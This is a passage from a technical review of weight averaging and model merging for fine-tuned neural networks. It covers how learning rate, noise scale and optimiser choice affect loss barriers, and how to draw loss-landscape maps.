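An ensemble of the two models is a useful control because it doesn't depend on the path between them. If the ensemble does well and the averaged weights don't, the models are still complementary, but the network's outputs are too nonlinear along the line between their weights. If both do badly, the problem is more likely to be the endpoints. The ensemble adds almost no computation to a sweep because it reuses the endpoints' outputs.

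Wortsman and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts how the loss of the averaged model differs from that of the ensemble:

L_avg(α) − L_ens(α) ≈ ½α(1 − α)·[−L″_avg(α) + β²·E Var(Δf)].

Here L″_avg is the second derivative of the averaged model's loss along the path, Δf is the difference between the endpoints' output scores, and β rescales the scores so that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The variance is taken over classes, weighted by the averaged model's predicted probabilities, and E averages over images. Upward curvature therefore favours averaging the weights. The second term always favours the ensemble, but it is small if the endpoints give similar scores or the averaged model is confident.

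The derivation assumes that the output scores are nearly linear along the path. Wortsman and colleagues tested the prediction on 21 pairs drawn from the pretrained model and models fine-tuned at 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. It correlated strongly with the true difference once they excluded the models trained at 10⁻⁴. They did not expect it to be accurate at that rate, because those models lie far from the pretrained weights. This fits the previous section's explanation that connectivity depends on nearly linear outputs, and suggests that for this model and task the outputs stop being nearly linear between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

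### Averaging the two ends of a range

A practitioner with a finished sweep might wonder whether to choose the best single model or to average two of them. Wortsman and colleagues compared these options for many one-dimensional ranges of settings. For a range from h_a to h_b, they averaged the models at the two ends and computed

Acc(average of the models at h_a and h_b) − max over h in the range of Acc(model at h).

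This is a harder test than the midpoint gain, which compares the averaged model only with the mean accuracy of its two endpoints. Suppose the models at the two ends of the range are 76% and 77% accurate, and one in the middle is 78% accurate. An averaged model with 77.8% accuracy would have a midpoint gain of 1.3 points but fail this test by 0.2 points.

In most of the learning-rate ranges, the average of the two endpoint models beat the best single model. The notable exception was a range with 10⁻⁴ as its left endpoint, where Wortsman and colleagues report a high error barrier between the two models. They conclude that 10⁻⁴ is too high for fine-tuning this model with AdamW.

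In grids that included learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 3·10⁻⁴, the most accurate individual models typically came from 10⁻⁵ and 2·10⁻⁵. At some of the extreme rates, the fine-tuned model was often worse than the starting model. So at least some of the rates that make averaging work poorly also produce poor individual models.

### The angle between two displacements

Models that have moved in different directions from the pretrained weights tend to gain more from averaging. The angle φ between their displacements measures this:

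cos φ = (θ1 − θ0)·(θ2 − θ0) / (‖θ1 − θ0‖ · ‖θ2 − θ0‖),

where θ0 is the pretrained model. An angle of 0° means that both models moved in the same direction, and 90° means that their movements had nothing in common. For the two clip-art models of Neyshabur and colleagues, the distances given earlier imply an angle of about 69°.

Wortsman and colleagues found that the midpoint gain correlated with this angle across pairs of CLIP models with different seeds, learning rates and augmentation. Changing the learning rate or augmentation between the two runs allowed larger angles than changing the seed alone. They computed the angle from the main weight matrices and left out the learned scales of the normalisation layers, which tend to be positive and could distort it.

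Some correlation between the angle and the midpoint gain is likely. Two models with the same displacement are the same model, so their midpoint gain is exactly zero. As the angle grows, each model has more movement that the other lacks, and averaging halves it. This keeps the movement the models share and removes much of the noise if the unshared movement is mostly training noise, but it could do harm if the unshared movement is useful.

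The plot doesn't establish that a larger angle causes a larger gain, because runs with different settings also differ in accuracy and in how far they moved. It also leaves out every model trained at 10⁻⁴ or above. Wortsman and colleagues note that accuracy decreases along the path when the rate is too large, so the correlation describes pairs that already average reasonably well. The accuracies combine ImageNet with the five altered test sets, where averaging weights did better relative to ensembles than on ImageNet. The angle is therefore useful to report in a sweep, but it can't replace measuring accuracy along the path.

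### A sweep on satellite images

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches, on FMoW, a collection of satellite images. They used AdamW at seven rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, with a warm-up followed by a cosine schedule. They trained longer at lower rates to bring every run to a training loss near zero: 20 epochs at 10⁻⁵ and above, 30 at 5·10⁻⁶, 40 at 3·10⁻⁶ and 100 at 10⁻⁶. They ran three seeds at each rate and averaged each of the three possible pairs of models.

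The gain from averaging rose with the learning rate (r = 0.981), and the gain at 10⁻⁴ was four times as large as at 10⁻⁶. But the models trained at 10⁻⁴ were the least accurate before averaging, and the best averaged models came from 3·10⁻⁵.

Some invented figures show how both results can hold at once:

| Learning rate | Mean endpoint accuracy | Midpoint gain | Accuracy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
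| 10⁻⁶ | 66.0% | 0.5 points | 66.5% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 69.0% | 0.9 points | 69.9% |
| 3·10⁻⁵ | 69.5% | 1.2 points | 70.7% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 65.0% | 2.0 points | 67.0% |

Between the last two rows, the gain rises by 0.8 points but the endpoints lose 4.5, so the averaged model gets worse. The best learning rate for averaging has the highest sum of endpoint performance and gain, and it can be well below the rate with the highest gain.

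The correlation is less informative than its size suggests. The seven rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, are very unevenly spaced on a linear scale. If r was calculated from the rates and not their logarithms, the highest rate alone accounts for about two-thirds of their variance, so r depends heavily on that one setting. Longer training at the lowest rates may also confound the correlation, but it can't explain any differences among the four highest rates, which all used 20 epochs.

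Zhang and colleagues report similar results for two other networks pretrained on ImageNet: a smaller vision transformer, also fine-tuned on FMoW, and a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-T, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. For both, the highest usable rate was 10⁻³, ten times higher than for CLIP, and 10⁻⁴ was in the middle of their range. Whether a rate is high therefore depends on the model, and a rate copied from a paper about a different model may be much too high or too low.

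They attribute these patterns to the effective noise scale, which combines the learning rate, batch size and momentum. The next section explains it.

Other sweeps also produced the best merged model at a moderate learning rate. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the merged model's accuracy rose from 79.2% at 10⁻⁶ to 81.3% at 2·10⁻⁵, then fell to 80.7% at 5·10⁻⁵. The models they merged were fine-tuned on different tasks, so these accuracies show how well the models' displacements combine and don't measure a barrier.

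*A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (2026) derives an upper bound on the merged model's error and recommends a small learning rate for fine-tuning, because one component of the bound grows with the square of the rate. The bound only limits how large the error can be, so it doesn't predict which rate is best. In the satellite-image sweep, the lowest rate gave the smallest gain from averaging, so choosing too low a rate would give up most of that benefit.

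### Why the two studies differ at the highest rates

The studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Wortsman and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
| Task | ImageNet | FMoW satellite images |
| Training length | 10 epochs at every rate | 20 to 100 epochs, to near-zero training loss |
| High-rate pair | 3·10⁻⁵ with a rate ten times larger | 10⁻⁴ with 10⁻⁴ |
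| What they report | Error over a plane | Accuracy of the average and its gain |
| Result | Error rises on the path | Largest gain, but the weakest endpoints |

The barrier in the ImageNet contour plots involves a rate of 3·10⁻⁴, three times the maximum in the satellite-image sweep. Zhang and colleagues chose that maximum, 10⁻⁴, because training failed to converge above it. The plots therefore don't contradict their result, but the separate finding by Wortsman and colleagues that 10⁻⁴ is already too high on ImageNet does.

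The models in each satellite-image pair were trained at the same learning rate, while the ImageNet comparisons of learning rates paired models trained at different rates. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested both equal and unequal rates by merging a CLIP model fine-tuned on FMoW with one fine-tuned on RESISC45, a different satellite-image dataset. Pairs with similar, moderately high rates merged best, and models trained at 10⁻⁴ were the least compatible with models trained at other rates. This supports the idea that unequal rates make a high-rate model harder to average. But even two models trained at 10⁻⁴ merged less well than two trained at 3·10⁻⁵, so the mismatch in rates can't be the whole explanation.

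An averaged model can improve on the mean error of its two endpoints even when error rises along the path between them. Suppose a good model has an error of 20%, a poor one has an error of 40%, and the model averaged from them has an error of 26%. The averaged model gains 4 points over the endpoints' mean of 30%, yet its error is 6 points higher than the good model's. When both endpoints are equally poor, the gain can be large simply because there is more room to improve. Weak endpoints probably explain part of the disagreement, but Wortsman and colleagues describe a high barrier between their models, which suggests that error peaks between the endpoints rather than just rising from the better one to the worse one.

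*To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (2023) gives independent evidence that leaving the pretrained basin damages the endpoint models. It studies methods that repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate during fine-tuning to collect several different models from one run. These methods could not leave the basin without a significant loss of quality. If a sweep finds a barrier only at the highest learning rates, the models it separates may therefore have lost much of the benefit of pretraining.

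A learning rate that looks acceptable for a single model may be too high for one that will be merged. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) reports a test with a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, that added together the weight changes from fine-tuning on handwritten digits and on satellite images. Higher rates reduced the accuracy of both the individual models and the combined one, but the combined model's accuracy fell faster.

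ImageNet has far more images than FMoW, so 10 epochs on ImageNet can involve more steps than 20 epochs on FMoW, and more steps at a high learning rate can move the weights further. The tasks also differ in how much they require CLIP's features to change. No experiment varies these factors independently, so the published results can't separate the effects of task, training length and architecture.

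The data show that a tenfold difference in learning rates doesn't create a barrier when both rates are low enough. Equal rates of 10⁻⁴ can give a positive midpoint gain, at least on one task, and the rate with the largest gain need not give the best averaged model. Resolving the remaining questions would require training three seeds at 3·10⁻⁵ and three at 10⁻⁴ on a single model and dataset, then measuring the full path for all 15 pairs. Repeating the six runs at twice the length would also test the effect of training time.

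Until then, 10⁻⁵ to 3·10⁻⁵ is a sensible starting range for fine-tuning CLIP with AdamW on a dataset of reasonable size. Wortsman and colleagues got their best individual models in that range, and Zhang and colleagues got their best averaged models at the top of it.

### Safe rates do not transfer between optimisers

All these numbers are for AdamW or similar optimisers. When Wortsman and colleagues compared optimisers on the same CLIP model, they used 3·10⁻⁵ for Adam, AdamW and RMSProp but 0.1 for plain SGD, which is more than 3,000 times higher.

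SGD and Adam turn a learning rate into a step in different ways. SGD multiplies the gradient g by the rate η, so its first step has length η‖g‖. Adam also divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. On the first step, this estimate equals the gradient's own size, so the division leaves only the sign, and every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about η. In a network with p weights, that step has length about η√p, which is about 1 for 100 million weights and a rate of 10⁻⁴, however small the gradient is. At the same rate, Adam's first step is therefore about √p/‖g‖ times as long as SGD's. This ratio depends on the model and the data, so there is no fixed conversion between the two optimisers' rates.

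In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) compared the size of Adam's first step with SGD's for CLIP ViT-B/16, using one training image per class. With both learning rates at 10⁻⁴, Adam's first step was 82 times as large as SGD's on EuroSAT, a satellite-image task, 126 times as large on a texture dataset and 213 times as large on pet photographs. They then lowered Adam's rate until its first step was the same size as SGD's. Across six datasets with 1 to 16 images per class, this raised Adam's mean accuracy from 14.5% to 76.0%, compared with 74.9% for SGD.

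Without that correction, a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ ruined CLIP in these experiments, even though it was usable for the same architecture on FMoW. Mrabah and colleagues attribute the failure to the tiny training sets, which make Adam underestimate the typical gradient size and take steps that are too large. The safe range of learning rates can therefore change with the amount of data, even with the same model and optimiser.

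The choice of optimizer can also change the pattern in a sweep. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their ConvNeXt-T experiment with SGD instead of AdamW, higher learning rates still increased the gain on CIFAR-10's own test images, but not on a newer test set collected to resemble them. With AdamW, the gain increased on both. At low rates, SGD needed 20 times as many steps as AdamW to reach a training loss near zero.

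Training the two models in a pair with different optimisers adds another difference between them. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) pretrained GPT-2 models with AdamW and with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. The two optimisers produced weight matrices with visibly different singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The pattern of these values stayed the same along low-loss paths between two models from the same optimiser, but changed along a low-loss path from an AdamW model to a Muon model. Because these models were only pretrained, the result doesn't show whether fine-tuned models from different optimisers are linearly connected. Still, a sweep meant to isolate the learning rate should use a single optimiser, and should be rerun if the optimiser changes.

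## How the learning rate moves solutions apart

A higher learning rate can separate two fine-tuned models in three ways. It moves each model farther from the pretrained weights, enlarges the random differences between runs, and can push a run out of a region where the loss curves too sharply for steps of that size. The extra distance and noise often make averaging more useful, as long as both models stay in the same basin. But a run that is pushed out may settle in a different basin, and the average of the two models can then fall on the loss barrier between the two basins.

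### Longer steps and noisier steps

After a fixed number of steps, a run at a higher learning rate has usually moved farther from its starting weights, but much of this is only a difference in speed. If the steps are small and the gradients exact, 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.001 and 100 steps at 0.01 follow almost the same path to almost the same place, because the rate times the number of steps is 1 in both cases. Two models can therefore be far apart just because one hasn't finished training.

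Noise behaves differently. Suppose that each batch of B examples gives the true gradient plus a random error with variance σ²/B. In a direction where the loss is flat, these errors add up like a random walk, and after T steps they have moved the weight by an amount with variance

T · η² · σ²/B = (ηT) · (η/B) · σ².

For runs with the same ηT, the variance is proportional to η/B. Two runs with different batch orders have different errors, so the expected squared distance between them is twice this variance. In the example above, the pair trained at 0.01 would end up about three times as far apart as the pair trained at 0.001, even though the average displacement is the same at both learning rates.

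In a direction with curvature λ, the gradient keeps pulling the weight back towards the minimum, and the variance settles at

ησ² / [B · λ · (2 − ηλ)].

When ηλ is small, the weight's variance is proportional to η/B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, and it decreases as the curvature λ increases. But as λ approaches 2/η, the variance grows without limit.

### When the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the rate

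The limit 2/η applies even without noise. On the quadratic loss ½λw², the gradient is λw, so one step takes w to (1 − ηλ)w. If ηλ is below 2, the weight gets closer to the minimum at every step. If ηλ is above 2, each step lands farther from the minimum, on the opposite side.

A real loss isn't quadratic, so a run that overshoots may land in another valley. A made-up example shows how, using a quarter of the one-weight loss from Singh and colleagues:

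f(w) = (w² − 1)²/4.

The two minima are still at w = 1 and w = −1, with zero loss. Both runs start at w = 2, where the gradient is 6 and the curvature is 11. With a learning rate of 0.1, the curvature limit is 2/0.1 = 20, which is above 11. The first step goes to 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, and the run converges to 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the limit is 4, which is below 11. The first step goes to 2 − 3 = −1, where the gradient is zero, so the run stays there. Both runs reach zero loss, but their average, w = 0, has a loss of 0.25.

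The same start gives a less tidy pattern at other rates:

| Rate | 2/rate | First step lands on | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.65 | 3.1 | −1.9 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.9 | −2.2 | Diverges |

Every learning rate above about 0.18 exceeds the limit at the starting point, but the run at 0.3 stays in its original basin, and the run at 0.65 crosses into another basin and then returns. So a rate above the limit makes a change of basin possible but not certain.

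The curvature also changes during the run. Two steps at 0.1 bring the weight to about 1.27, where the curvature is 3.8. Raising the rate to 0.5 at that point is safe because 3.8 is below the limit of 4 for that rate, and the run ends at 1. This is how a warm-up, which starts with a low rate and raises it gradually, can keep a run in the basin where it began.

Altıntaş and colleagues found a similar pattern in small networks that started from the same random weights. They used Adam to train pairs of one-hidden-layer networks on handwritten digits. The barrier in test error was 0.06 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.001 and 2.86 points at 0.005, but a warm-up over the first 10 of 200 epochs reduced the latter to 0.23. In four-layer networks without nonlinearities, the same increase in the rate raised the barrier from 0.07 to 47.7 points, although the trained networks were more than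 90% accurate at both rates. These results are about the most direct evidence available that a higher rate alone can create a barrier between two good models. They don't prove that curvature was the reason, since a warm-up also reduces the noise in the first few epochs.

### The catapult effect

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, worked out what happens in a wide network when the rate starts above the limit. Their simplest model has n hidden neurons, no nonlinearity and one training example, with an input of 1 and a target of 0. Its output is f = u·v/√n, where u and v are the two layers of weights, and its loss is f²/2. The curvature is λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n. More precisely, λ is the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, which in wide networks is a good stand-in for the largest curvature of the loss. One step of gradient descent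 changes the two quantities as follows:

f(t+1) = [1 − ηλ(t) + η²f(t)²/n] · f(t)

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + [ηf(t)²/n] · [ηλ(t) − 4]

These equations are exact. For example, if n = 1,000 and η = 1.5, with f = 1 and λ = 2 at the start, the curvature λ is above the limit 2/η ≈ 1.33.

| Step | Loss | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 1.97 |
| 5 | 185 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 37 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 3.8 | 0.22 |

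At first f²/n is tiny, so the curvature hardly changes, and the output roughly doubles and switches sign at each step. At this rate, it takes only about log n steps before f² is no longer small compared with n. The curvature then starts to fall, as the second equation shows. By step 6 the curvature is below 1.33, and from then on the loss shrinks towards zero. Lewkowycz and colleagues called this the catapult effect.

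In this model, training has three phases, set by the learning rate and the initial curvature λ0. At learning rates below 2/λ0, the curvature stays constant and the network behaves like its first-order Taylor expansion. Between 2/λ0 and 4/λ0, in the catapult phase, the loss first rises, and training then finds a minimum with lower curvature. Above 4/λ0, the curvature rises and training diverges. Lewkowycz and colleagues saw the same phases in ordinary deep networks, except that ReLU networks kept training at rates up to about 12/λ0. The initial rise in the loss lasted fewer than ten steps, so a log that records the loss once per epoch would miss it.

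None of this requires SGD noise, so two copies trained on identical batches at different learning rates can still reach different solutions. The *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) describe the catapult as a move to a different region of weight space, and say that the transition at 2/λ0 gets sharper as networks get wider.

The exact thresholds shouldn't be applied to fine-tuning, because Lewkowycz and colleagues used squared loss and plain SGD on randomly initialized networks. They expected similar behaviour with cross-entropy but did not test it, and they note that momentum raises the highest stable learning rate. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) found a catapult effect with logistic loss, a two-class form of cross-entropy, but only for linear networks and under conditions on how separable the classes are.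 In a fine-tuning run with AdamW and a warm-up, logging the loss at every step early on is useful because a brief spike is a reason to suspect that the run has left the region around the pretrained weights.

### Changing the rate partway through training

Sadrtdinov and colleagues looked for the barriers that such jumps cause. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 in two stages of 200 epochs, each at a constant learning rate. The first-stage rates covered a very wide range, while the second-stage rates were all low enough for training to converge. From each first-stage checkpoint, they trained one network at the lowest second-stage rate and another at the highest, then measured the barrier and the angle between the two networks' weight vectors. Both stages used the same images, so the first stage isn't pretraining in the usual sense.

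Normalisation layers complicate an experiment like this. If a layer's output is normalised, doubling its weights doesn't change the network's output, but it halves the gradient and means that a step of a given length turns the weight vector through a smaller angle. The effective learning rate is therefore η/‖θ‖², which drifts as the weights grow or shrink. Sadrtdinov and colleagues prevented this drift by making the whole network insensitive to the scale of its weights and holding their norm fixed.

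| First-stage rate | End of the first stage | Solutions after the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Converges to a minimum | Connected, unless the second rate is much higher than the first |
| Slightly too high to converge | Loss hovers at a moderate level | Close together, connected and about equally accurate at every second rate |
| Higher | Loss hovers at a higher level | Farther and farther apart, with a growing barrier in training error |
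| Very high | Accuracy stays at chance | Almost at right angles, with barriers close to chance level |

The catapult effect also explains the exception in the first row. Training at a low rate can end in a minimum with high curvature. A minimum with a curvature of 500 is stable at a rate of 0.001, where the limit is 2,000, but unstable at 0.01, where the limit is 200. Raising the rate to 0.01 therefore pushes the network out of that minimum, and it converges somewhere else. The new solution was usually more accurate, so a barrier between the two solutions doesn't mean that the high rate made the model worse.

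Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest that at the rates in the second row, the network bounces between the walls of a bowl during the first stage without reaching the bottom. Any lower rate then takes it down into the same low-loss region. At higher first-stage rates the network never finds a single bowl, so the second-stage rate affects where it ends up. Adding a stage at a second-row rate before the final drop recovered most of the lost accuracy, and the network did almost as well as one that had started at that rate.

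A standard ResNet-18 with momentum, weight decay and augmentation gave broadly the same results. A small vision transformer trained with Adam did too, though the advantage of the middle range was less clear. In fine-tuning, the pretrained checkpoint takes the place of the first stage, which suggests that a fine-tuning rate far above the rate at the end of pretraining is risky. The analogy is loose because a new task also has a new loss with its own curvature.

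### Leaving the pretrained basin

An earlier study from the same group, *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, did use transfer learning. Its main experiments fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet without labels, on CIFAR-100. The first model came from ordinary fine-tuning over 25 epochs, for which the best learning rate was 0.05. Each later training cycle started from the previous model, raised the rate again, lowered it along a cosine curve and saved the result. The table compares sets of five models. Disagreement is the share of test images on which two models predict different classes, divided by the larger of their error rates and multiplied by 100.

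| How the models were trained | Mean accuracy of one model | Disagreement | Accuracy of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fine-tuning, rate 0.05, 25 epochs | 86.0% | 66 | 87.3% |
| Cycles at 0.0125, 25 epochs | 85.9% | 47 | 86.6% |
| Cycles at 0.1, about 12 epochs | 85.3% | 72 | 87.1% |
| Cycles at 0.2, 100 epochs | 82.5% | 81 | 85.6% |

Only the last group had an accuracy barrier between its first and fifth models, and averaging the weights of those models failed. After leaving the basin, the models disagreed about as much as models fine-tuned from separately pretrained networks, which had a disagreement score of 80, but they were less accurate. The models from separate pretraining had a mean accuracy of 86.0%, and their ensemble reached 88.1%.

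The last group had both the highest rate and the longest cycles, so their effects can't be separated from the table alone. In a variant where every cycle starts from the first fine-tuned model, models trained at a rate of 0.2 with cycles of about 12 epochs stayed in the basin with a mean accuracy of 85.8%, and their weight average did as well as their ensemble. With 100-epoch cycles at the same rate, mean accuracy fell to 83.7% and averaging failed. The time a run spends at a high rate therefore matters as well as the rate itself. With CLIP on ImageNet, the good and bad cycles had the same length and differed only in their peak rate, about 2.5·10⁻⁵ for the good ones and 7.4·10⁻⁵ for the bad ones. That fits the range that worked in the CLIP sweeps.

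The researchers also kept the learning rate of 0.2 and the 100-epoch cycles but added a penalty on the distance from the first fine-tuned model. Mean accuracy rose from 82.5% to 85.7%, and ensemble accuracy from 85.6% to 87.3%. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the test set, but they tried only three values, which can't account for a three-point improvement. This is good evidence that the distance itself reduces accuracy, and that a high learning rate is harmful mostly because it lets the model move too far from the first one.

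Averaging the independently fine-tuned ResNet-50s did not improve on a single model, while averaging models from moderate cycles did. The study attributes the difference to a more convex part of the basin. But ordinary fine-tuning in these experiments began with a random output layer, whereas the cycle models all inherited theirs from the first fine-tuned model. If each independent run started with a different output layer, some of the difference may come from mismatched output layers.

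### The effective noise scale

Runs can also drift apart through noise without any sudden jump, and the learning rate isn't the only setting that controls the noise. Zhang, Theus and colleagues combine the main ones in the effective noise scale,

S = η / [B(1 − μ)],

where μ is the momentum. The ratio η/B is the one from the random-walk calculation. Momentum enters because the optimiser keeps reusing old gradients: at μ = 0.9, each gradient contributes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or ten times its immediate step. A rate of 0.1 with a batch of 128 and a momentum of 0.9 gives S = 0.0078. Halving both the rate and the batch size leaves S unchanged, and removing the momentum divides it by ten. The full formula also multiplies by the variance of the gradients, which depends on the data, the augmentation and the current weights. S leaves that out, so it is only useful for comparing runs that are otherwise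 alike.

To test it, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Each experiment began with one long run at a constant rate. They trained two branches from checkpoints along the run, using different seeds and lowering the rate to zero, then averaged the two. As the constant rate increased, the gain from averaging fell with batches of 16 but rose with batches of 128 or 256. When they plotted the gain against S, both trends fell on one curve that rose to a peak and then declined. A DenseNet-121 on Tiny ImageNet, with 1,220 averaged models in all, gave a curve of the same shape.

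They then changed one setting at a time:

| Setting | Dataset | Value with the larger median gain | Value with the smaller median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | CIFAR-100 | 0.2: +1.2% | 0.01: +0.2% |
| Batch size | CIFAR-100 | 16: +1% | 256: almost none |
| Momentum | CIFAR-100 | 0.9: +1.0% | Low or none: +0.2% |
| Weight decay | Tiny ImageNet | 0.0005: +1.2% | Other values: +0.5% |

The learning-rate comparison is the most convincing because both rates produced models with about 75% accuracy, which means weak endpoints can't explain the larger gain. The batch-size comparison is less well controlled because every run had 200,000 steps, which is 64 passes over CIFAR-100 with batches of 16 and 1,024 passes with batches of 256.

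Weight decay isn't in the formula, but it affects the noise through the same drift that Sadrtdinov and colleagues had to remove. In a network with normalisation layers, the weights tend to grow during training, which lowers the effective rate η/‖θ‖² and therefore the noise. Weight decay limits this growth and so keeps the effective rate higher. If this explanation is right, weight decay shouldn't matter in a network without normalisation. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found no trend in a plain fully connected network. Training and averaging both failed when either the weight decay or the learning rate was too high.

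The pattern also appeared in a small two-layer transformer language model trained with AdamW on simple children's stories. Averaging reduced the loss more at higher learning rates, even among models with the same loss before averaging. At a learning rate of 0.001, adding weight decay made this reduction larger. The strongest weight decay, 0.1, had the largest effect but slowed training, while 0.01 gave some of the benefit with little slowdown.

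In every experiment in the table, the learning rate also affected the shared run before the branches split. A high rate might help by leading that run to a better region, by spreading the branches more widely, or both. One result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that the spread of the branches matters. Late branches from a run with a cosine schedule, whose rate is already low near the end, gained less from averaging than branches from a run that had kept its rate high.

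Altıntaş and colleagues, by contrast, report that batch size, momentum and weight decay had little effect on connectivity. The two findings are compatible because Altıntaş and colleagues measured barriers, which can't show an improvement, and most of their networks were small and had barriers near zero to begin with. One exception in their figures is a two-layer linear network trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.005, which had a test barrier of 0.11 points with batches of 30,000 and 1.30 points with batches of 1,024.

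### Why noise helps averaging and then hurts it

More noise pushes models apart, but a moderate amount improves their average because averaging cancels the spread within a valley. In the double-well loss, suppose that noise leaves one model at w = 1.2 and the other at 0.8. Their mean loss is 0.04, but their average is at the minimum, with zero loss. With more noise, the models might be at 1.4 and 0.6. Their mean loss is now 0.17 and their average still has zero loss, so the gain from averaging has quadrupled. But if one model crosses to −1 while the other stays at 1, both have zero loss and their average lands on the hill between the two valleys, with a loss of 0.25.

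In practice, training runs lower the learning rate before they stop, which removes most of the jitter in directions where the training loss is strongly curved. The remaining differences are mostly in directions that the training data hardly constrain, but they can still affect predictions on test images. Zhang and colleagues found that as the learning rate rose, the features of the two branches became less similar and the gain from averaging the branches increased. When they first averaged the last few checkpoints within each branch, averaging the branches added less, as one would expect if the first average had already cancelled some of the noise.

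The gain can also disappear without a barrier. When Zhang and colleagues mapped the test landscape around pairs of ResNet-18s, both low and high noise gave wide, flat corridors between the two models, and only intermediate noise gave a dip in the middle. At least some high-noise pairs on the falling side of the curve were therefore still connected but no longer complemented each other. A shrinking midpoint gain at higher learning rates is thus not enough to conclude that the models have left their shared basin without looking at the whole path.

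The curvature measurements are just as mixed. Zhang and colleagues measured the eight largest Hessian eigenvalues of their networks and found that the high-rate solutions were sharper, whereas the catapult effect predicts that high rates lead to flatter minima. They trained the networks for hundreds of epochs and lowered the rate to zero by the end, so the final curvature could exceed the limit that the initial rate had set.

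### What the optimiser changes

The formula for S describes SGD. Adam rescales the gradients, so the noise no longer grows with η/B in the same simple way, and the limit on curvature applies to the rescaled curvature. In eight-layer linear networks, Altıntaş and colleagues found a barrier of 0.06 points with SGD at a rate of 0.01, but about 70 points with Adam at both of the rates they tried. Those networks started from random weights, and fine-tuned models trained with AdamW are often connected, so the result is a reason for caution about Adam at the start of training more than about Adam in general.

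An optimiser can also favour a particular kind of solution. Earlier proofs show that if AdamW converges, no weight is larger than 1 divided by the weight decay. If Muon converges, the same limit applies to the largest singular value of each weight matrix. These conditions allow different sets of solutions. Zhang, Kim and colleagues build on these proofs by constructing a dataset for a network with two hidden neurons, on which the two sets lie in separate pieces of the zero-loss region. Every path between the sets, straight or curved, reaches a squared-error loss of at least 0.5. In very wide networks, the zero-loss region is in one piece, and whether the two sets overlap depends on the weight decay.

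When both models were trained with the same optimiser, the choice between AdamW and Muon made little difference to the loss barrier between them. Zhang, Kim and colleagues pretrained small GPT-2 models from separate random starts on five text datasets, aligned them, and measured the barrier on the straight line between them. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.45 for AdamW pairs and from 0.18 to 0.43 for Muon pairs. On four of the five datasets, the barriers for the two optimisers were within 0.05 of each other. Allowing one trained bend in the path reduced every barrier to 0.06 or less.

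The low-loss path from an AdamW model to a Muon model, mentioned earlier, was also bent. Its endpoints had losses of 3.51 and 3.48, and the loss at the reported points along it never went above 3.55. The stable rank of the weights, which is higher when the singular values are more equal, rose steadily from 61 to 140 along the path.

Models on such mixed paths did slightly worse than the endpoints on the kind of text they were trained on, but better on a different dataset. This suggests that differences between optimisers can be a useful source of diversity. However, the comparison favours the models in the middle, because training the bend gives them extra optimisation that the endpoints did not get.

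## How to draw the loss landscape and what the picture says about generalisation

A contour map of the error around two fine-tuned models can show a barrier between them, or a better model that lies off the line joining them. A wide, flat basin on the map is much weaker evidence that the models generalise (do well on examples outside the training set). In fine-tuned models, flatness has been at best weakly related to generalisation, although many papers treat it as a sign that a model generalises well.

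### Building the plane

Three points that don't lie on one line define a plane, so the pretrained weights θ0 and two fine-tuned models θ1 and θ2 fix the map completely. The steps are:

1. Subtract the pretrained weights from each fine-tuned model to get the displacements d1 = θ1 − θ0 and d2 = θ2 − θ0.
2. Divide d1 by its length to get the first axis, u1.
3. Remove the part of d2 that lies along u1, which leaves v = d2 − (d2·u1)u1. Divide v by its length to get the second axis, u2. (This is the Gram–Schmidt procedure.)
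4. Choose a grid of coordinates (x, y), and at each one build the network θ0 + x·u1 + y·u2.
5. Measure the loss and the error of every network, and draw contours through points of equal value.

The earlier rules for a line also apply here. All three models need matching heads, and a network with batch normalisation needs its statistics recomputed at every grid point.

Suppose the displacements d1 and d2 have lengths 3 and 4 and the angle between them is 60°. The pretrained model sits at (0, 0) and θ1 at (3, 0). The part of d2 along the first axis has length 4·cos 60° = 2, and the rest has length 4·sin 60° = 3.46, so θ2 sits at (2, 3.46). The average of the two models is at (2.5, 1.73). Because the axes have unit length and meet at right angles, distances on the map are true distances in weight space. The two models are 3.61 apart, and their average is 3.04 from the pretrained weights. A good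 test of the code is to build the network at (2.5, 1.73) and check that its weights match the average of the two models' weights.

Step 3 is easy to get slightly wrong. The recipe in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020) subtracts cos(u, v) times the first vector, which is correct only if both vectors have the same length. In the example, this would leave (0.5, 3.46), at 82° to the first axis, so the map would be skewed.

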